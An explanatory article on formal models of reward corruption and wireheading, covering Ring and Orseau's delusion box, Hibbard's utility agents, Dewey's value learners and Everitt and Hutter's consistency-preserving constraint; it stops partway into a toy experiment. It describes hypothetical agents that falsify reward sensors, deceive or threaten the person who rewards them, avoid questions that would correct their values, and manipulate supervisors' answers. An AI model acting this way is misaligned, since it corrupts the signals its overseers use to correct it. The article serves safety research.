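# Reward corruption and value reinforcement learning: formal agent models of 2016 and 2017

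## Reward, utility and agents that learn what to value

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through reward. The agent acts on its surroundings and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many rounds it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Its designers only have to make sure that reward arrives when they are satisfied, without having to define a good chess move or a clean kitchen.

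Reinforcement learning depends on the reward being correct. A sensor can fail, the program that computes the score can have a bug, a person who gives rewards can be deceived, and a capable enough agent can change the signal itself. In 2016 and 2017 Tom Everitt, then a doctoral student at the Australian National University, his supervisor Marcus Hutter, and colleagues there and at the AI company DeepMind built mathematical models of agents whose reward may be wrong. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats reward as evidence about an unknown goal and restricts the agent's actions so that it gains nothing by falsifying that evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies when an agent can learn the true reward from data that may be false. Both papers build on a theory of idealised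 agents that Hutter began in 2000, and on work from 2011 and 2012 about how such agents go wrong.

### Agents, environments and beliefs

The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the situations that can arise) and a set of actions. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s) gives the reward in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In chess, a state is a position on the board, an action is a legal move, the transition function covers the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 in a won position, −1 in a lost one and 0 elsewhere. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The agent typically starts without knowing T or R and has to learn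 them by trial and error.

A Bayesian agent deals with this ignorance by holding a probability for every hypothesis about its environment. It starts from a prior, revises the probabilities after each observation, and plans with whatever beliefs result. To score an action it runs through every observation that could follow, the best action after each of those, and so on into the future. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write the calculation as a pair of equations:

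v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

Here h is the history of actions and observations so far, and ρ(o | ha) is the agent's probability of observing o next if it takes action a. The utility u(h) is a number for how good the history is, and the weight w sets how much the utility at that time step counts. The agent takes the action with the highest v. Because u alone defines the agent's goal, one can change the goal without changing the rest of the model. A reinforcement learning agent is the special case in which u(h) is the latest reward.

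Hutter's AIXI is the ideal case of such an agent. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could be generating its observations, and a program of n bits gets prior weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, defines AIXI as the Bayes-optimal agent with this prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised for prediction. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, note that AIXI is the most intelligent agent under the definition Hutter proposed with Shane Legg, which equates intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. No computer can run AIXI, because the prior is uncomputable, but it is useful as a limit. If even AIXI pursues the wrong thing, more computing power will not fix the problem. AIXI also has known flaws, and Aslanides's thesis *AIXIJS*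 (2016) lists too little exploration and poor performance under some priors. Another limitation is that it only maximises a reward that comes from outside, which Wyeth and Hutter (2025) were still working to change in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

### Wireheading

Everitt and Hutter use a chess program to introduce the central problem. The program gets reward 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will find that it can alter its sensors so that they always report 1. This is called wireheading, where the agent takes control of its own reward signal, or of the evidence about what it should value, instead of doing the task. The word goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which a rat pushed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre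 of its brain.

Nothing has malfunctioned in the chess agent's reasoning. Write B(s | a) for the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) for its probability of observing reward r in that state. In a one-step setting the agent picks the action that maximises

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r.

The state of the board matters in this sum only because it affects r. An agent that wins four games in five expects a reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per game from honest play, and close to 1 from resetting the sensor. Better predictions make the problem worse because they make the sensor easier to find and the reward from resetting it more certain.

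Aslanides ran a small version of this. A computable variant of AIXI that plans six steps ahead searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets the agent modify itself. As soon as that tile comes within six steps, the agent abandons the search and heads for it. Once there, everything it perceives carries maximum reward, so no action is better than any other and the agent does nothing useful again.

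An agent could also target the person who gives the reward instead of the sensor. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch imagines a man named Bob who rewards AIXI by pressing a button. A smart enough AIXI could threaten Bob, deceive him, or get someone else to press the button instead.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau tested whether an agent with a goal other than reward would leave its inputs alone. They divided the environment into an inner part, which holds everything of substance, and a "delusion box", which the inner part's output passes through before reaching the agent. With each action, the agent also sends the box a program that rewrites the next observation however the agent chooses. At first the program changes nothing. The agent does not know about the box initially but learns about it by exploring. P denotes the probability the agent assigns to the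 box's existence.

Their reinforcement learning agent uses the box to set its reward to 1. To favour honest work as much as possible, the argument assumes that if there is no box, trying to use one earns nothing and honest work earns the maximum. If P is the agent's probability that the box exists, trying the box is worth at least P, while honest work is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), where r̄ is the average reward from honest work when the box exists. Trying the box is therefore worth more once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two thirds when r̄ is 0.5 and about 91 percent when r̄ is 0.9. Exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary, so only an agent that already earns perfect reward from honest work would keep doing it.

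The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations match a target, halved for each step of delay. It can program the box to output the shortest matching sequence of observations. If that takes 3 steps and reaching the goal without the box takes 10, using the box is better whenever P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly, programs the box to output trivially predictable observations and block out the inner environment, where it might make mistakes.

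Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers would expect. Its utility rises as its history becomes less probable under its beliefs, so it gains from observations that rule out hypotheses. The output of a box it has programmed itself rules out no hypotheses about the world outside the box, so the agent keeps observing the inner environment. Ring and Orseau consider a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and claim only that it will not use the box *consistently*. They present all four results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems, though the argument about the reinforcement learning agent is hard to dispute.

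Removing the reward signal does not by itself prevent self-delusion. The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal and still deludes itself, because its utility depends on its observations, which it controls. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids this problem, but nobody can give it a task such as playing chess or cleaning a house.

A wireheading agent may be neither passive nor harmless. In the second half of the paper, the environment can overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because only losing the program that sets the box can still lower its reward.

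### Hibbard's utility agent

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered within a year. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that the agent compute utility in two steps. It first infers a model of the environment from its history. It then applies a utility function to the states of that model, weighting each possible state by its probability. In the one-step notation above, such an agent maximises

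V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s),

and the observed reward r has dropped out altogether. The chess agent would assign 1 to a board on which it has won, whatever its sensors report. Everitt and Hutter compare this with Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that offers perfect, pleasant delusions: a reinforcement learning agent would plug itself in, and a utility agent would not.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples. In one, the environment has three hidden on-off variables that run through a fixed cycle, with a 1 percent chance at each step that one of them flips out of turn. The agent observes two of them and earns utility 1 whenever its guess matches the third. It can also overwrite its two observations, which amounts to having a delusion box. Once it has learned the model, its expected utility is the probability that its guess is right. It therefore chooses not to overwrite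 its observations, because it would then be unable to detect the random flips and the accuracy of its guesses would fall towards 50 percent.

False observations harm the agent here because they spoil the information it needs to act well. This harm depends on the world being unpredictable. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model has no further need to observe, and would neither gain nor lose anything by deluding itself. He also says that two examples are not a proof for a broad class of agents.

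The larger difficulty is writing u. Designers define the utility function before the agent's model exists, so their description has to match something the model will later contain. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must then find what corresponds to John Smith and to health in its model, and it fails if it finds no match. This can work for a named person with a measurable condition. Everitt and Hutter doubt that it works for an instruction like "make humans happy", especially if the model is a neural network whose internal states the designers cannot read. Reinforcement learning has neither problem, which is why people keep returning to it.

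### Dewey's value learner

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey had already suggested a way to avoid writing the utility function. He presented it at the same conference where Ring and Orseau presented the delusion box. Dewey's agent does not know its utility function and holds a probability distribution over candidates. The designers supply a rule for what counts as evidence. The agent scores a possible future by averaging the candidate utilities, weighted by how probable each candidate would be *given that future*, and picks the action with the best expected score.

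The online essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains the weighting with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can find out which at a small loss of utility. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 at home and 0.6 at work, which is farther away, a wrong delivery is worth 0, and checking subtracts 0.1. Without checking, the drone's best plan is to fly home, for an expected 0.5. If it evaluated checking by its present beliefs about what is valuable, it would expect at most 0.5 minus 0.1, or 0.4, and would not check. If it uses the beliefs it will hold after checking, it expects half of 1 plus half of 0.6, minus 0.1, or 0.7. A value learner therefore has to evaluate its options by its future beliefs in order to have a reason to learn.

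But the same feature means the agent can gain by controlling those beliefs. Suppose the drone can forge the customer's message to read "at home", which also lowers its utility by 0.1. If, under its rule of evidence, the message counts as genuine, the drone becomes certain that delivering to the house is right, and the forgery is worth 0.9, more than the honest check.

Dewey's scheme can avoid this problem if its rule takes the drone's own actions into account and treats a forged message as no evidence. The probabilities would then stay at one half each, the forgery would be worth 0.4, and no action could predictably raise the probability of a convenient utility function. But the designers have to supply this rule, and it has to be right about every channel by which the agent could influence what it learns, including people. The essay suggests testing an agent by asking whether pressing a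 magic button that could rewrite human brains would have positive expected utility for it. For a straightforward value learner whose updates come from humans, it may well. The essay proposes instead that the agent evaluate its plans with a model in which its actions cannot affect the updates, even where in reality they can.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, named the problem, worked out when it arises for some kinds of agent, and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Everitt and Hutter found the same weakness in the more concrete methods then available. In inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, the agent infers a person's goals from their behavior, and it can benefit from altering its sensory input until the evidence points to goals that are easier to satisfy.

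### The papers of 2016 and 2017

Before the Australian group took up the question, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a survey of the field (Yampolskiy, 2013), had concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for rational, self-improving machines above a certain capacity.

In a paper released in May 2016, Everitt and Hutter asked whether a person could direct an agent simply by handing out rewards, as with a reinforcement learner, without giving the agent a reason to falsify them. Their answer combines Dewey's uncertainty about the utility function with a restriction on actions adapted from a principle of Armstrong's. Everitt presented the paper in July 2016 alongside a companion paper he wrote with Filan, Daswani and Hutter (Everitt, 2016, slides for *Controlling Arbitrarily Intelligent Systems*). In the companion paper, they asked whether an agent able to rewrite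 its own policy or utility function would do so. In a third paper from the group that year, Martin, Everitt and Hutter asked what AIXI-like agents would believe about their own chance of dying, and when they would seek death.

Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Orseau, Hutter and Legg wrote the 2017 paper. Orseau, who was new to the project, was one of the inventors of the delusion box. A short version appeared at the IJCAI conference and the full version that August. The paper addresses a wider problem than the 2016 one, because a clever agent is only one source of false reward. Software bugs, faulty sensors and misled supervisors also produce it, even in systems of modest ability. Everitt and colleagues modelled all of these as a Markov decision process with an added function that may falsify the reward in each state. They asked how badly different kinds of agent do in it and what extra information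 would let them do better.

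## Value reinforcement learning: treating reward as evidence

Dewey's agent learns its utility function from evidence, but Dewey did not specify what the evidence should be. Everitt and Hutter chose the reward signal and called the scheme value reinforcement learning. The agent infers from a reward of 1 that its present state is probably worth 1. A doctor uses a thermometer reading in a similar way, as evidence about a patient, and gains nothing by warming the thermometer.

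Treating reward as evidence does not by itself stop an agent from falsifying that reward. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent that learns from reward in this way, and can take any action, behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser. They restrict the agent's actions to prevent this.

### From action to observed reward

In the model, the agent takes one action a, the world ends up in a state s, and the agent receives one reward. In the chess example, the action stands for the agent's play and anything it does to its sensors, and the state includes the final position. A true utility function u*, unknown to the agent, gives each state a number for how good it is. A teacher (the "principal" in the paper) looks at the state and gives an inner reward ř, which equals u*(s). For chess, the teacher could be a judge who gives 1 when the agent has won, −1 when it has lost and 0 otherwise.

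The inner reward then passes through a delusion function d, and the agent observes the result:

r = d(ř), where ř = u*(s).

If nobody has tampered with the sensor, d leaves every reward unchanged. If the agent has reprogrammed the sensor to report 1, d(ř) = 1 for every ř. The function plays the same role as Ring and Orseau's delusion box, except that it is part of the state, so tampering with the sensor leads to a state with a different d. The rest of the state, such as the position on the board, is the inner state. The model assumes that the teacher's verdict, ř, is correct, so any error in r comes from d.

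### Two sets of beliefs

The agent's beliefs have two parts, which Everitt and Hutter labelled "physics" and "ethics" in slides from June 2016. The physics part is B, which predicts states and observed rewards and is the same B that the reward maximiser uses. An accurate B models the sensor as well as the board, so B(r = 1 | s) is close to 1 when s is a state in which the agent has reprogrammed the sensor.

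The ethics is C. It starts from a prior C(u) over a class of candidate utility functions, and each candidate fixes exactly which inner reward the teacher would emit in each state. A state without a reward is no evidence about which candidate is true, so C(u | s) = C(u). Bayes' theorem then gives the agent's belief after an inner reward:

C(u | s, ř) = C(u) · [u(s) = ř] / C(ř | s).

The square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and C(ř | s) is the total prior probability of the candidates that give state s the value ř. The formula assigns probability 0 to every candidate inconsistent with the reward and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose four candidates have prior probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the second and fourth give the present state a value of 1. After an inner reward of 1, the second has probability 0.75 and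 the fourth 0.25.

The agent never sees ř, however. Everitt and Hutter therefore put the observed reward in its place:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s).

The formula treats every observed reward as if it came directly from the teacher, even in a state where, according to B, the sensor would report 1 whatever the teacher thought. Everitt and Hutter defend treating rewards this way only for their restricted agent, which they argue will not tamper with its sensor.

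In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter consider the alternative of telling the agent how each state distorts the reward and having it maximise the inner reward it infers. They think this would probably solve the problem directly, but they doubt that anyone could write the description. It would have to identify, in the agent's own representation of the world, every way a sensor might have been altered. The designers may be unable to read that representation, as with Hibbard's utility agent.

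With both beliefs in place, the value of an action is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s),

where the sum runs over all states, rewards and candidate utility functions. For each state and reward that might follow, the agent works out what it would then believe about u* and how good the state would be by those beliefs. It uses its later beliefs, as the sandwich drone did, so that it has a reason to learn.

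### Why the agent reduces to a reward maximiser

The proof takes a few lines. Fix a state s and a reward r, and consider the part of V(a) that involves u, which is the average utility of the state under the agent's later beliefs:

Σ C(u | s, r) · u(s).

Every candidate with u(s) ≠ r has probability 0 by now and contributes nothing. Every remaining candidate has u(s) = r, so it contributes r times its probability. The probabilities of the remaining candidates sum to 1, and the whole expression equals r. Putting this back into the value gives

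V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r,

which is the formula for the reinforcement learning agent. C has vanished. The designers may have put great care into the prior over utility functions, and it makes no difference to what the agent does. Whenever the agent expects to see a reward of 1, it also expects to conclude that it is in a state worth 1, so for planning purposes the two are the same.

The proof needs a condition that Everitt and Hutter do not state. The posterior has C(r | s) in its denominator, so for every state s and reward r that the agent considers possible under the action, at least one candidate with positive prior probability must give s the value r. The condition holds if there are finitely many states and the class contains every way of assigning rewards to them, each with positive probability. A small class can violate it, as the class in the paper's worked example does.

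### A chess player that loses on purpose

In that example there are three possible rewards, −1, 0 and 1, and two inner states the agent can bring about. One is neutral and in the other the agent has lost. (Everitt and Hutter leave out a win to keep the numbers small.) The agent controls the outcome perfectly and can combine either inner state with any delusion function. It has two candidates for u*:

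| | Neutral | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | −1 |
| u2 | 0 | 1 |

The true utility function is u1, and the agent correctly assigns it the higher probability, with C(u1) = 2/3 and C(u2) = 1/3. Under these beliefs, a loss has expected utility 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3 and the neutral state has expected utility 0, so the agent should avoid losing.

Now suppose it loses and also sets the sensor to report 1. The observed reward is certain to be 1. Of the two candidates only u2 gives a loss the value 1, so

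C(u2 | loss, r = 1) = (1/3 · 1) / (2/3 · 0 + 1/3 · 1) = 1.

The agent will be certain that losing was the goal all along, and the value of the action is 0 · (−1) + 1 · 1 = 1. Staying in the neutral state with an honest sensor brings a reward of 0, which both candidates predict, so the beliefs stay at 2/3 and 1/3 and the value is 0. The agent therefore loses deliberately and fakes the reward. The same calculation gives the value of other combinations, if the agent expects the teacher's inner rewards to follow its prior:

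| Option | Reward the agent expects | Later belief in u2 | V(a) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, honest sensor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 (probability 2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 0 or 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Lose, sensor swaps 1 and −1 | 1 (probability 2/3) or −1 (1/3) | 1 or 0 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Lose, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | undefined | undefined | 0 |

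The last row conflicts with the paper. Everitt and Hutter put the value of the neutral action at 0 for *any* delusion function, reasoning that both candidates value the neutral state at 0. Of the 27 delusion functions possible with three reward levels, nine leave a reward of 0 unchanged, and the claim is correct for those. The other 18 turn it into 1 or −1, which neither candidate allows in the neutral state, so C(r | s) is 0, the posterior is 0/0, and the value is undefined. Applying the equivalence proof here without its condition would give a value of 1 for the stuck sensor, which contradicts the paper's 0.

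The definition can be repaired by having the agent either keep its prior beliefs when it meets an impossible reward or set all its posterior probabilities to 0. Both repairs make the neutral action worth 0 under every delusion, which saves the claim about the example but breaks the equivalence for these actions. A plain reward maximiser with its sensor stuck at 1 is indifferent to losing, while the value learner strictly prefers to lose, because a reward of 1 is credible to it only after a loss. If the designers add a third candidate that values the neutral state at 1, with however small a prior, the equivalence returns for the stuck sensor and the value learner becomes indifferent too. In every version, losing with a faked reward scores 1 and beats staying neutral with an honest sensor, which scores 0 with the two original candidates and only the third candidate's small prior probability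 when that candidate is added.

### Indirect wireheading

Everitt and Hutter call this behaviour indirect wireheading. The agent tampers because the false evidence will point to a utility function that is easier to satisfy. It does so even though it does not value reward for its own sake and no candidate utility function in the example refers to sensors.

Direct wireheading happens when the utility function itself favours delusion. An example is u(s) = d(u′(s)), where u′ generates the inner reward and d turns it into the observed reward. This function values a state by the reward the agent would observe there, so the best states are those with the sensor stuck at its maximum. An agent with this goal wireheads even though it has nothing to learn. A utility function that depends only on the inner state gives the agent no such reason to wirehead, because d drops out of the expected utility.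 An agent that learns its goal also has trouble ruling out a candidate like u(s) = d(u′(s)). If u′ matches the teacher's verdicts, the candidate agrees with every observed reward, whether or not anyone has altered the sensor, so no amount of data is evidence against it.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, call a data corruption incentive "direct" when an agent prefers to falsify its training data because the false data will raise its score. The chess agent has that motive, so what the 2016 terminology calls its indirect wireheading corresponds to a direct incentive in the 2018 terminology.

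Ordinarily, a Bayesian agent cannot plan to become more confident of a chosen conclusion. If a test has a one in three chance of confirming a hypothesis, it has a two in three chance of refuting it, and on average the agent's belief stays the same. This depends on the agent using the same probabilities to predict the evidence and to interpret it. The chess agent uses B to predict that the faked reward will certainly be 1, but uses C to interpret that reward as if it had only a one in three chance of appearing after a loss. Its belief in u2 therefore rises from 1/3 to 1, with no risk of falling.

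In a talk in July 2016, Everitt showed that the incentive disappears if C does both jobs. Replacing B(r | s) with C(r | s) in the value makes the reward cancel, which leaves

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s).

A loss is then worth −1/3 whatever the agent does to its sensor. But such an agent cannot predict what an altered sensor will report. If its sensor changed by accident, it would learn from the false rewards as if the sensor were unchanged. The 2016 paper instead keeps both beliefs and restricts the agent to consistency-preserving actions, which are those after which the two beliefs agree.

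An agent that is unsure of its values can still manufacture evidence about them. Its uncertainty makes this possible, since an agent already certain of u1 could not persuade itself of anything else. The June slides give a cruder example, in which an agent assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that people want cake and that they want death. It can bake a cake, kill someone, or kill someone and fix the reward at 1. The first two actions are worth 0.5 each and the third is worth 1, so the agent kills and becomes certain that killing was right. The slides omit a fourth option, baking a cake and fixing the reward, which would also score 1. If the agent had that option, it would be indifferent between baking and killing, whatever it believed about people's wishes.

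### Learning from actions and advice

Reward is only one kind of evidence about what a teacher wants. Everitt and Hutter let r stand for any evidence about value, so their model also covers inverse reinforcement learning and a form of apprenticeship learning in which the agent asks the teacher what to do in its current situation. For inverse reinforcement learning, r is an action the teacher takes, and C(r | s, u) is the probability that a teacher with utility function u would take it in state s. For apprenticeship learning, r is an action the teacher recommends, and C(r | s, u) is the probability that such a teacher would recommend it.

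They expect the same incentive to falsify the evidence in both cases but do not prove it. The equivalence with reward maximisation cannot carry over literally, because a teacher's action is not a number the agent can add up, but the incentive does. Each combination of state and evidence has an average utility under the agent's later beliefs, and an agent that controls the evidence will choose whatever evidence makes this average highest.

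Suppose the chess agent learns from the judge's face. After a loss, a judge who holds u1 frowns nine times in ten, and a judge who holds u2 smiles nine times in ten. If the agent loses and feeds itself a false image of a smile, its belief in u2 rises from 1/3 to 9/11, so the expected value of the loss is 9/11 − 2/11, or about 0.64. This is less than the 1 it could get by faking a reward, because a smile is weaker evidence, but more than the 0 it gets from the neutral state. The claim about the neutral action holds without exception here, because every expression is possible under both candidates, so the posterior always exists, and any mixture of u1 and u2 gives the neutral state 0.

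A reward predictor, the component that learns a reward function from data such as a supervisor's answers, can be misled without a forged signal. The 2018 report describes a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils. It asks its supervisor which to make, in words that almost guarantee the answer "paper clips". The supervisor gives that answer, which misleads the robot's reward predictor. Everitt and Hutter note that a more intelligent predictor would have detected that the question allowed only one plausible answer and learned nothing from the reply.

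An agent can also increase its expected utility by not asking which values are right. In 2015, Armstrong described an agent, again split evenly between cake and death, that can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It already knows that its programmers would say cake is right if it asked. Asking would lead it to bake one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and can cause three deaths at half weight, for a utility of 1.5, so it does not ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the question answered.

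*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later gave a general account that cites the 2016 paper. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift the reward function it expects to end up with. They tested this in a small grid where an agent asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, becoming a doctor gives 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The agent trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error.

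In one version the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". The trained agent walks to the mother, hears her answer, and walks back to collect the money, scoring 9.5. Going straight to the money would have saved four steps whichever career was correct, but the agent learns from the mother's answer only after she gives it. In another version both parents say "doctor". The agent avoids them, stays half convinced that it should be a banker, and takes the money for a nominal score of 4.9. Under the reward function its parents would have given it, it earns −0.1, whereas going straight to the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

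## The consistency constraint and why it removes the incentive to wirehead

The chess agent loses on purpose because B and C disagree about a faked reward. Everitt and Hutter therefore forbid the agent any action after which the two beliefs would disagree. They call an action a *consistency preserving*, or CP, if

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s with B(s | a) > 0.

The right side is, as before, the total prior probability of the candidates that give s the value r. The condition must hold in every state the action might lead to. The restricted agent then picks the CP action with the highest V(a), which it computes with the same formula as the unconstrained agent.

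The CP condition only compares two probabilities that a program can look up, so the designers do not have to foresee which sequence of limb movements would subvert a camera. A simpler rule that forbade every action that alters the sensor would again require somebody to recognise an altered sensor in a representation that may be unreadable. However, the CP condition is weaker than the designers would like, because it catches tampering only when the tampering makes B and C disagree, and some tampering leaves them in agreement.

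### Conservation of expected ethics

The idea comes from Armstrong, who began with the rule that a Bayesian agent's belief stays the same on average. If the agent is about to learn whether o is true, then for any hypothesis h

P(h | o) · P(o) + P(h | not o) · P(not o) = P(h).

Armstrong wanted the same to hold for values. For every candidate u and every action, the expected later probability that u is correct should equal the present probability. He called this conservation of expected ethics.

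An agent that is undecided between cake and death, and thinks its programmers are equally likely to give either answer, satisfies the principle when it asks them. Its belief in cake will move from 1/2 to either 0 or 1, so its expected belief is still 1/2. An agent violates the principle if its belief in cake is 1/2 even though it knows the programmers will answer "cake", because asking is certain to raise that belief to 1. If it followed the principle, it would already believe in cake before asking, and would gain nothing by not asking.

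Everitt and Hutter illustrate the principle with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. In a note, they describe the self-deluding version as looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

Armstrong found that an agent can satisfy this form of the principle and still prefer not to ask which values are right. Suppose the agent gives cake and death each a 1/2 chance of being the right thing to make. It can make three of one item but only one of the other, and it will learn which is the easy one before it has to choose. If it doesn't ask, it will make three of the easy item, for an expected value of 1.5. Now suppose that if it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the hard item is the right one. It would then make one of that item and get 1, so it prefers not to ask. Yet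 its average belief in cake is 1/2 whether it asks or not, because the problem is symmetric. But given that cake is easy, asking lowers its expected belief in cake from 1/2 to 0. Armstrong's stronger principle therefore requires the expected belief to stay the same conditional on any fact.

Everitt and Hutter cite the weaker version, but the condition they use is closer to the stronger one, because they impose it separately in each state that may follow the action:

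Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u).

The condition has to hold in each state, because a condition that only averaged over states would allow the agent to wirehead. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and there are two equally likely candidate utility functions. One gives X the value 1 and Y the value −1, and the other gives them the reverse. Under the agent's current beliefs, each state is worth 0. If the agent fixes its sensor at 1, it will become certain of the first candidate in X and of the second in Y, so it now expects a utility of 1. Its average belief in each candidate is still 1/2, which satisfies the weaker principle, but the state-by-state condition is violated in both X and Y.

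Armstrong and colleagues later published a chess example of the same gap. A coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two goals but not the sides. Each goal still has probability 1/2, so the expected goal is the same. The agent swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the coin is part of the state, the CP condition rules out the swap. It also rules out leaving the goals alone, because either way B gives one goal probability 1 once the coin has landed, while C stays at 1/2. The 2016 model assumes that a state by itself is no evidence about u*, which is false when the goal depends on a coin in the state.

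### The proof

Take a CP action, a state s that it may lead to, and a candidate u. Before the reward arrives, the agent's expected later belief in u is

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s).

Because the action is CP, B(r | s) and C(r | s) are equal and cancel, leaving C(u) · Σᵣ [u(s) = r]. A utility function gives each state exactly one value, so exactly one of the brackets is 1 and the expected belief in u remains C(u).

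Dividing by C(r | s) is safe here. If no candidate allows a reward r in state s, then C(r | s) is 0. For a CP action, B(r | s) is then 0 too, so the agent never expects to see that reward, and the undefined posteriors that complicate the unconstrained agent do not arise.

Now group the terms of the value by state and candidate:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s) · (Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u | s, r)).

The part in the large brackets is the expected later belief, which equals C(u). Therefore

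V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

and the observed reward no longer appears. This is the formula for Hibbard's utility agent, with an average over the candidates in place of the function that Hibbard's designers had to write. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the restricted agent avoids wireheading in the same sense as a utility agent does. It can still learn, because its belief stays the same only on average. The reward that actually arrives may move it a long way.

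A shorter argument gives the same result. For the unconstrained agent, V(a) is expected reward. In a state that a CP action may lead to, the expected reward is Σ B(r | s) · r, which equals Σ C(r | s) · r, which is the average of u(s) over the candidates. Expected reward and expected utility are therefore equal for CP actions. An ordinary reward maximiser restricted to CP actions would make the same choice as the value learner, so when the agent takes only one action, the protection against wireheading comes entirely from the constraint.

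### The chess numbers again

If the chess agent loses with its sensor stuck at 1, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, but C assigns it only 1/3, the prior probability of u2, so the action is not CP. The two options with an accurate sensor are CP and keep their values of −1/3 for losing and 0 for the neutral state, so the agent no longer loses on purpose.

Everitt and Hutter add a more surprising claim. They say that two kinds of tampering are also CP in this example, whichever state the agent picks: sticking the sensor at 0, and swapping 1 with −1. Their reason is that both preserve the relative likelihood of evidence for u1 and u2. Their own definition gives a different answer:

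| Option | Rewards B predicts | Rewards C predicts | CP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, honest | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Neutral, stuck at 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Neutral, 1 and −1 swapped | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Neutral, stuck at 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Lose, honest | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | yes |
| Lose, stuck at 0 | 0 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | no |
| Lose, 1 and −1 swapped | 1 (2/3) or −1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | no |
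| Lose, stuck at 1 | 1 | −1 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | no |

The claim holds in the neutral state but fails in the losing state. The failure matters little for the sensor stuck at 0. Neither candidate allows a reward of 0 after a loss, so if the agent keeps its prior when it receives an impossible reward, its expected belief doesn't change and the loss is worth −1/3, as the paper states. The failure matters more for the swap, which raises the expected belief in u2 from 1/3 to 2/3 and makes losing worth +1/3. If the swap were CP, the agent would go back to losing on purpose.

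The theorem still holds because it covers only actions that meet the definition. The conference version omits the numerical examples. In a note there, Everitt and Hutter say only that an agent could technically delude itself through a CP action, and the second and third rows of the table confirm this.

If the two candidates were equally likely, the swap would be CP after a loss. The agent would neither gain nor lose by swapping, but it would then learn the exact opposite of the truth. A month after the 2016 paper, Armstrong (2016) made the same point in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* about agents that learn by asking people. An agent could build a robot that predicts people's answers and rewires the people to give the opposite ones. If the agent thinks both answers are equally likely, its expected belief does not change. The 2016 model assumes a truthful teacher, so it cannot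 represent a rewired one, but a swapped sensor has the same effect on what the agent learns.

### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter also tested the constraint in a small program with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor settings (accurate, sign inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3). There are seven reward levels, from −3 to 3. The ten candidate utility functions have the form c₀ + c₁ · s + c₂ · sin(s + c₂), which gives constants, straight lines, waves and sloping waves, and the prior gives more weight to the simpler ones. The agent can go to any state.

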